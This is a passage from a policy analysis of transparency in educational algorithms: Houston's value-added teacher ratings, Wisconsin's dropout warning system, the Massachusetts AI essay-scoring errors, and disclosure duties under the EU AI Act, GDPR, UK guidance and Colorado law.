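By results day, Ofqual had largely met the requirements for data and algorithmic transparency, but it was weaker on implementation transparency. It had tested the model on past data, but schools did not see how the model would affect their own students until the grades were issued. Ofqual could have shown each school the grades its 2019 students would have received under the formula. One case is not enough to establish that this would have kept the model in use. People may have objected to the principle that a school's past results should limit its current students, and a clearer explanation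 would only have made that principle more obvious. Students also had two grades to compare, as in the university class that Kizilcec described, where seeing original and adjusted grades side by side made students angry again.

### Teacher ratings in Houston

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by how much their students' test scores grew. It used EVAAS, a "value-added" model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the growth of a teacher's students with the state average.

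The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) sets out how the district turned this into a rating. The software divided the teacher's growth score by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the score was:

index = growth score / standard error

An index of 2 or more meant "well above" average, and an index below −2 meant "well below". An index between −1 and 1 meant no detectable difference from average. If a teacher's students grew by 3 points less than average, a standard error of 1.4 would give an index of −2.1 and a rating of "well below", while a standard error of 1.6 would give −1.9 and a rating of "below". An expert for the teachers testified that there was no meaningful difference between −2.01 and −1.99.

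From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and the share of those teachers who left rose from 20.3% to 25% over three school years.

Teachers received an overview of value-added measurement, a general description of the method, a guide to reading their report, and a list of the students linked to them. They did not get the equations, the software or the full test data behind their scores. The district didn't have the equations or software either, because SAS treated them as trade secrets. The district admitted that it never checked the scores it received and that no teacher could reproduce one. The teachers' expert couldn't reproduce a score either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would have.

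The district said in a list of frequently asked questions that it would not recalculate a single teacher's score, because SAS would have to rerun the analysis for the entire district, at extra cost, and this might change every other teacher's report. The judge, Stephen Smith, wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility". If one wrong score could alter all the others, a teacher would need the data behind every score to verify her own.

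The nine teachers and their union argued that this violated the constitutional right to due process, which entitles a teacher facing dismissal to be told the reasons in enough detail to show any error. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas agreed that the evidence supported them. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have their samples retested because the samples no longer existed. A description of the laboratory's general methods was not enough in that case, and the district court applied the same reasoning to the description of EVAAS in Houston.

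The district replied that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business. Smith accepted this, but wrote that the remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets intact. This remedy is narrower than forcing a company to publish its code. SAS could keep its code secret, but a public employer might be unable to dismiss people based on its output.

The district also said that the score was only one factor and that the Constitution did not require that teachers be able to reproduce it "down to the last decimal point". Smith found the first claim hard to believe, given the district's targets for removing low-rated teachers. On the second, he noted that the scores were calculated to two decimal places, so an error of a hundredth could change a rating.

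The district won on the other claims. Smith held that using EVAAS was not irrational, since the law lets governments use "blunt tools" and one of the teachers' experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. He also rejected claims that the system was unconstitutionally vague and denied teachers equal protection.

The court ruled before trial, and the district settled in October 2017, so the case was never tried. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. The teachers' union AFT says the district agreed to restrict its use of value-added measures, set up a panel to discuss appraisals and pay $237,000 in legal costs. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) describes the agreement more strongly, as a promise to stop using the system.

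Algorithmic transparency was missing in Houston, but publishing the equations would not have been enough for teachers to check their scores, because each score also depended on the test results of other teachers' students across the state. A datasheet would have described this data only in general. Teachers needed the actual records, and schools can't simply hand out other children's test results. An independent auditor with access to both the records and the code could have checked the scores without publishing either.

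The district was partly transparent about implementation. It told teachers that they could lose their jobs over a low score and that it would not promptly correct mistakes. Disclosing this bad procedure did not improve it, but gave the teachers evidence to use in court.

The case does not prove that any particular teacher's score was wrong. Smith used "accuracy" to mean only that SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data, and the teachers won on this point because nobody outside the company could tell whether it had. Another court might weigh the same facts differently.

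### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

In Wisconsin, by contrast, the method was public. The state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used machine learning to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. Its designer, Jared Knowles, described the model in a public paper, *Of Needles and Haystacks*, and the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction directed schools to the paper. The software tried dozens of algorithms and picked the one that performed best, and its documentation was also public.

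Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, examined the results using data and models from the state. Their main data covered about 215,000 students who had received DEWS predictions in eighth grade and had since reached graduation age. Nearly 97% of students labeled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those labeled high risk.

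DEWS was therefore good at sorting students, yet most of the students it labelled high risk graduated on time. In a fact sheet, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction had warned schools that not all the students DEWS identified would drop out, and compared the score to a car's "check engine" light.

Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated students' chances of graduating. According to the department, a score of 60 meant that 60% of similar earlier students had graduated. But non-White eighth-graders with scores of about 60 graduated at a rate of 80%, as did White students with scores of only about 35.

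Perdomo and colleagues call the general understatement benign because students with higher scores did graduate more often, and schools mainly used the scores to decide whom to help first. That defence works when a school compares students within one group, but not across groups. If a school ranked everyone by score, a White student would get help before a non-White student with the same real risk. The defence also fails when a counsellor tells a parent that a child has a 60% chance of graduating, because the figure itself would be inaccurate.

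The news site The Markup reported in its investigation *False Alarm* that an internal state analysis had found a false-alarm rate 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students. Perdomo and colleagues found the scores more accurate for non-White students, but both findings can be true if the false-alarm rate is the share of eventual graduates who received a warning.

Suppose a hypothetical system flags students at risk of not graduating in two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 750 students graduate, including 240 of the 400 the system flagged. In the second, 950 graduate, including 35 of the 50 it flagged. Warnings are wrong less often in the first group (60%) than in the second (70%). But 32% of the graduates in the first group had received a false alarm, compared with about 4% in the second. A counsellor deciding how far to trust a warning will care about the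 first comparison, while a student worried about being labelled will care most about the second. An authority that published only one of them could make the same system look fair or unfair.

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's public description listed attendance, suspensions, changes of school, test scores and "a combination of student demographic attributes", but did not name race. It said that these ensured a comparison with the most similar students possible. The technical literature gave more detail, but the students the system scored were unlikely to read it. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a former Milwaukee student, Mia Townsend, said she was "thrown for a loop" when a reporter told her about an algorithm that used race. She thought the state should use the figures to improve schools in "higher-risk" areas instead of labelling children.

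The state defended DEWS as a way to help students in time. In a statement quoted by PBS Wisconsin, it said that the system used the past to predict the future "in order to change course in the present". It is hard to establish whether DEWS did this. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that the state gave schools no prescriptive guidelines for acting on the scores and did not systematically record what schools did. The state did offer training and a guide that recommended starting with the high-risk group.

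*Delivery of State-provided Predictive Analytics to Schools* (Clune and Knowles, 2016), co-written by the designer of DEWS, listed improvements the state was considering, including a better understanding of how schools used the tool and more support and training. The department had also worked with a federal research laboratory to study how principals saw DEWS. In January 2023, the journalist Todd Feathers had to file a public-records request for that study, titled *WI DPI and Midwest REL DEWS study*.

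Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect on graduation by comparing students on either side of the cut-off for the high-risk label. Students whose scores differ by a fraction of a point are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation at the cut-off would probably result from how schools responded to the label. Among 1,888 students close to the cut-off, the high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label may have had no effect or a slightly harmful one. The estimate gives little information about students with very low scores, who were far from the cut-off.

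Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They built one model using only information about schools and districts, and another that also used each student's own records. With each model, they selected the 11% of students with the highest predicted risk, matching the share that DEWS labelled high risk. Of the students selected with the first model, 68% graduated, compared with 61% of those selected with the second. The researchers argue that helping either group would produce about as many extra graduates, because both include many students who might otherwise not finish.

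Their argument depends on the help working equally well in both groups, and a school-level rule would tend to miss struggling students at successful schools, as they acknowledge. But such a rule would be much easier to explain. A parent can understand that a school gets extra tutors because many of its students drop out, and nobody has to label a child. The rule is also close to what Townsend suggested.

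In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction told districts in a letter that it was pausing DEWS to explore tools that would "meet the current needs of school staff". The department did not mention race or accuracy in the letter. The pause came after the press coverage and the research, but the timing does not prove that either caused it.

Wisconsin met the requirement for algorithmic transparency better than most vendors do. It fell short on data transparency because it did not publish its comparison of error rates by race and described the demographic inputs vaguely. The biggest gap was in implementation transparency, because the state had not collected records of what schools did with a warning. Perdomo and colleagues could see that about two-thirds of districts logged in each year, but not whether a counsellor then spoke to anyone. Without those records, it is also unclear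 whether DEWS failed because the predictions were unhelpful or because schools had too little to offer the students it flagged.

### Essay scores in Massachusetts

The Lowell teacher who spotted the scoring errors in Massachusetts reported them in mid-July 2025, when districts could still query the preliminary results. A district official reread three essays. One went from zero to six, and the other two were off by one and two points. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports that the state's testing contractor, Cognia, then investigated, rescored the affected essays and re-examined random batches of others. The problem was resolved by early August. The state gave its public account in September, after the broadcaster NBC10 reported the story.

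Massachusetts's rules for checking scores are public. According to the Massachusetts Department of Elementary and Secondary Education's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System* (2025), software gives the first score to essays in grades 3 to 8, and a trained person also scores 10% of them. In grade 10, a person and the software both score every essay. Any essay the software can't score goes to a person.

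A 10% check should have found this fault. If the errors were spread at random through grades 3 to 8, people would have reread about 140 of the roughly 1,400 affected essays. Perhaps they did and nobody followed up the differences, or perhaps the fault arose after the check. Averages could also have hidden it, because even 1,400 wrong scores would be under 0.2% of the 750,000 essays and would barely have changed the software's overall rate of agreement with human scorers. A monitoring rule based on average accuracy would not have stopped the system, but one that sent every large disagreement to a supervisor might have caught the essay that scored zero.

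The department defended itself by saying that the safeguards had worked. It described the fault as a temporary technical issue and said that releasing preliminary results to districts was one of its ways of checking scores. This defence has some merit, since Cognia corrected the scores within weeks of the first report. But that safeguard depends on teachers checking scores unpaid and remembering how well each child writes. They can easily spot a zero for a good essay, but they probably won't notice a four that should have been a five, and few will query a score that is too high.

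*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* reports the department's estimate that the fault affected an average of one or two students' scores in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district. Many corrections may have been too small to change a student's final result, or the department may have been counting something else. A short incident report could have explained the discrepancy, what the technical issue was, and why the human check did not catch it.

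Implementation transparency was therefore the strongest of the three here, though incomplete. Districts saw the results early, knew how to object and got an answer. The Lowell teacher had the essays in front of her and needed someone to look at them again, which did not require her to know what model the software used or whose essays it was trained on.

That would not have been enough in Houston, because teachers could not recognise a wrong value-added score and the district could not audit a calculation it was not allowed to see. Correcting one teacher's score might also have changed all the others, whereas Cognia could rescore one child's essay without affecting anyone else's. People who can judge an output for themselves can find and correct errors without knowing the algorithm. When they can't judge it, a right to complain is of little use unless someone independent can repeat the calculation.

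## What the law requires to be disclosed, and to whom

A lawsuit in Houston established that teachers lacked the information they needed to check their scores. Legislators can instead decide in advance who must disclose what, and to whom. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to do this. It places duties on the provider (the company that develops a system) and the deployer (the organisation that uses it, such as a school). Most of these duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk.

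### Which educational systems are high-risk

The Act lists four high-risk uses in education and vocational training:

- deciding who gets into an institution, or assigning people to one
- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer what a student learns next
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access
- monitoring students during tests and detecting prohibited behaviour

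An autograder falls under the second use. An early-warning system is harder to place, because predicting dropout isn't on the list. A company could argue that a score meant for offering help neither evaluates learning nor determines anyone's level. That argument would be much weaker if a school used the score to keep students out of an advanced class.

The Act treats educational AI as high-risk only if someone intends it for one of the four listed uses, which do not include planning lessons or explaining photosynthesis. People often wrongly claim that all educational AI is high-risk. Kieser and colleagues first write that educational applications are "mostly" high-risk, but then conclude that every AI system in education carries the full set of duties.

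Even a system with a listed use can be exempt under Article 6(3) if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's past marks and flags any that depart from the teacher's usual pattern. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people.

A company that claims the exemption must write down its reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 and removed the summary of those reasons from the database entry. A school can still see which ground the company relies on, but only the authorities can ask for the full assessment.

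The Act also bans using AI to infer students' emotions in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It doesn't cover software that follows only rules written by people, so England's 2020 grading formula might have fallen outside it.

### The duties under each requirement

**Data transparency.** Article 10 covers many of the same topics as the Transparency Index. Providers of high-risk systems must keep track of where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned them, and what they assumed. They must look for biases and gaps, and the data must suit the place and the people the system is for. But Article 10 doesn't require providers to show any of this to schools.

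The records go into a technical file under Article 11, along with the system's logic, the main design choices, signed test reports and a plan for monitoring the product after release. The Act uses the word "datasheets" for the part about training data. The file covers all three requirements, but it is written for the authorities. Small and medium-sized companies, which include many ed-tech firms, may fill in a simplified form.

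Article 53 separately requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The official template requires the main sources, including the most heavily used websites, but not a list of individual works. Makers must also give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. If one of those companies makes a high-risk product, it and the model's maker must agree in writing on what information and technical access the maker will provide.

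**Algorithmic transparency.** Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions they can understand. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups. The Act doesn't specify a measure of accuracy, so the provider of an early-warning system could report a high overall accuracy without telling the school how many of the warnings were wrong.

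**Implementation transparency.** Under Article 14, providers must design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, override it, stop it and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much. Article 26 requires the school to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. The school must also monitor the system, report serious problems and tell people that it is using a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

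Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when a school bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The school must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation largely describes the school's own procedure, so a school could give one without knowing how the model works.

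| Requirement | Duty | Who owes it to whom | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Suitable data, checked for bias (Article 10) | Provider; no direct recipient | December 2027 |
| Data | Summary of training content (Article 53) | Maker of a general-purpose model to the public | August 2025 |
| All three | Technical file (Article 11) | Provider to authorities | December 2027 |
| Mainly algorithmic | Instructions, accuracy and limits (Article 13) | Provider to school | December 2027 |
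| Implementation | Means of human oversight (Article 14) | Provider to school | December 2027 |
| Implementation | Trained overseers, monitoring and notice (Article 26) | School to staff, provider and students | December 2027 |
| Implementation | Explanation on request (Article 86) | School to the person affected | August 2026, but only on paper |

Companies mostly check their own compliance. Among the listed uses, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as face recognition. However, anyone can complain to the national authority, which can obtain the technical file. Since the 2026 amendments, equality bodies and similar organisations can also request documents through that authority. This comes closer to the independent check that was missing in Houston, but it still depends on somebody first suspecting a problem.

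### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the July amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which would have made compliance more expensive.

According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026, companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless this is obvious. Generative tools must mark their output as artificial in a form that software can detect, and the grace period for older tools ended on 2 December 2026.

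A duty to promote "AI literacy" has applied to schools and companies since February 2025, but the 2026 amendments weakened it. Organisations originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient understanding. Now they must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. A single training session on writing prompts might be enough, even if teachers learned nothing about the system's errors.

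The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since August 2026, because it is outside the postponed part of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies them doesn't apply until December 2027. A student who invoked the right today would probably be told that no system yet counts as high-risk.

Companies can keep selling products released before December 2027, such as an essay marker, without meeting the high-risk duties until they significantly change the design. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, which matters for generative products because vendors update them often. Systems intended for public authorities, which would presumably include those for many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

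### An essay marker, from company to pupil

Suppose the rules are fully in force and a company sells a system that uses another firm's general-purpose model to mark final-year essays. In the company's tests, the system's scores differ from experienced teachers' scores by an average of 4 points out of 100. For pupils still learning the language of the test, the average difference is 7 points. One of these pupils gets 52, and the school turns her down for an advanced course that requires 55.

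| Who | What they receive | Do they learn about the 7 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Documentation from the model's maker, plus its own test results | Yes |
| School | Instructions with accuracy figures, limits and advice on oversight | Probably, if the company thinks group figures are "appropriate" |
| Teacher who oversees the marker | Training and the authority to change a mark | Only if the school passes it on |
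| Pupil | Notice that the school uses the system and, if she asks, an explanation of the decision | Not necessarily |

The 7 points are the most useful fact in the case, because they show that a score of 52 is too uncertain to justify turning the pupil down. A teacher who knew this would have good reason to mark the essay again. But the school could truthfully answer the pupil's request by saying that the software proposed a mark, a teacher confirmed it and it was below the threshold. She would then know what role the system played, but not how unreliable it was for pupils like her.

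Providers of high-risk systems must put their instructions for use in the public EU database, so a parent could in principle look up the accuracy figures there. But the parent would need to know the product's name, and the Act doesn't clearly require the school to include it in the notice. The preamble says only that the notice should cover the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation.

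Pupils would also usually have no right to an explanation of everyday marks, even if the marker made the same mistake every week, because a disappointing score on a weekly essay would rarely have a "similarly significant" effect. A school could go beyond the law by printing the likely margin of error beside every mark.

The law is less clear if a teacher pastes essays into a general chatbot. Under Article 25, an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can become its provider. Read literally, this could make a school responsible for writing a technical file about software it didn't build. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the product into a high-risk system.

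### Rights under data-protection law

Pupils in the EU already have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. They can request a copy of their personal data, and the EU's highest court has held that this data includes exam answers and an examiner's comments. The GDPR also requires information addressed to children to be in clear and plain language.

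The GDPR requires organisations to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" at least when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. In these cases, people can usually also ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. This is narrower than the general right to an explanation of automated decisions that Kieser and colleagues describe.

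If a teacher confirms the essay marker's score, the school can argue that the decision wasn't solely automated and that these rights don't apply. Adding a human check can therefore reduce what the pupil is entitled to know. The check may also catch few errors, since the tutors in Chen and colleagues' experiment accepted most of GPT-4's mistakes. The AI Act avoids this gap because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people make based on a system's output.

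Two rulings by the EU's highest court have strengthened the GDPR's protection. In 2023 the court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A pupil could try to apply this reasoning to an automated mark that teachers almost never change. In 2025, in a case about an automated credit check, the court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how a company actually used their data, and that handing over a formula is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must let a court or regulator weigh the competing interests.

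### British standards and Council of Europe guidance

The UK Department for Education published safety expectations for generative AI products in January 2025 and revised them as standards a year later. They are guidance for suppliers and schools, not a statute. Under this guidance, suppliers should explain in age-appropriate language what data they collect and why, test new versions before release, and have a way to handle complaints. They shouldn't use pupils' work to train models without permission.

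The standards are mainly about keeping pupils safe, so they are strongest on implementation. They don't call for anything like a full datasheet, and a supplier could follow them without telling a school how often its marking tool disagrees with teachers. They make the supplier that deals with the school responsible for the whole product, even when another company made the model. This helps schools, which have little chance of getting answers from OpenAI or Google themselves.

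The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU whose members include the United Kingdom, sets a higher standard than any of these rules in its *Transparency and Accountability* guidance. When a system makes recommendations about a child's learning, teachers and parents must be able to understand the reasoning, including the parameters used, and override the recommendation if necessary. Under the AI Act, only the school's overseer needs the power to override. The guidance also requires that consent be free and that refusing it carry no penalty. The students in Tsai and colleagues' focus groups felt they were not free to refuse.

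The guidance also calls for complaint procedures that children know about, can afford and can use. Possible remedies include an explanation, a correction, an apology or reinstatement. The pupil with 52 points would benefit more from a second marking than from a description of the software. The guidance is not binding, but the European Convention on Human Rights requires member states to provide an effective remedy.

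### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then repealed it before its main duties took effect. According to Smith and colleagues, the law would have required developers to tell schools how they had tested a system for performance and discrimination, document their checks for bias in the data, and publish a statement on how they managed the risk of discrimination.

The replacement is the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. Developers must describe the system's intended uses, its known limitations and the categories of training data, "to the extent known". They must also explain how to monitor the system and review its output. Test results aren't on the list, so a school could receive everything required and still not be able to work out how many of an early-warning system's alerts would be false.

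The new law does more for the person affected. A school that uses a covered system must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against a student, the school has 30 days to describe in plain language what the system did. On request, the student can learn the product's name, version and developer, and what kinds of personal data it used. The student can also ask for a review by a trained person who considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". For an essay, this should mean that the reviewer reads it, as the district official did in Lowell.

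These rights have large gaps. The law covers decisions about enrolment and educational opportunities but excludes "classroom personalization", so it doesn't apply to most classwork. Schools need to offer human review only where this is "commercially reasonable". Students can correct inaccurate data, such as a wrong attendance record, but have no right to correct a score or a prediction. Schools may handle requests through the procedures they already have under the federal law on student records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, so a family can't sue a school for breaking them.

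The law's details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general must adopt rules by 1 January 2027, and a draft went to a public hearing on 26 October. A legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay the law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

### Whether the rules deter useful tools

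Kieser and colleagues object that the AI Act's paperwork is expensive and could hold back low-stakes tools that help pupils learn at their own pace. They want the Act to classify educational systems more finely. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, makes a similar complaint about Colorado's rules on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. Crenshaw wants companies to have at least 12 months to comply after the final rules appear, and notes that the state hasn't published an estimate of the costs.

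The Act does not treat all educational AI as high-risk, though part of the European objection assumes it does. Most lesson planners and revision chatbots don't need a technical file. Some systems with listed uses can claim the exemption, and smaller companies can use the simplified form. A careful developer would keep many of these records anyway, because a company should know where its training data came from and how often its product is wrong before selling it to schools.

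The objection is stronger for adaptive tutors. The second use on the Act's list includes evaluating learning in order to steer it, which is what these tutors do. They may not qualify for the exemption either, because keeping a running estimate of what a pupil knows could count as profiling. A tutor that follows the three-in-a-row rule might fall outside the Act, since people wrote the rule, while one that learned its rule from past pupils could be subject to all the duties for choosing the next fractions exercise. One badly chosen exercise does little harm, and a teacher can easily correct it.

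Colorado's exclusion of classroom personalisation deals with this problem, but it also exempts small choices whose effects add up. A pupil who gets easier exercises all year, for example, may not be ready for the advanced class in the summer. A better dividing line might be whether a school uses the tutor's estimate to decide which class or course a pupil can join. Everyday practice would need only light documentation, but a company would have to show how accurate its estimates were before selling them for placement decisions.
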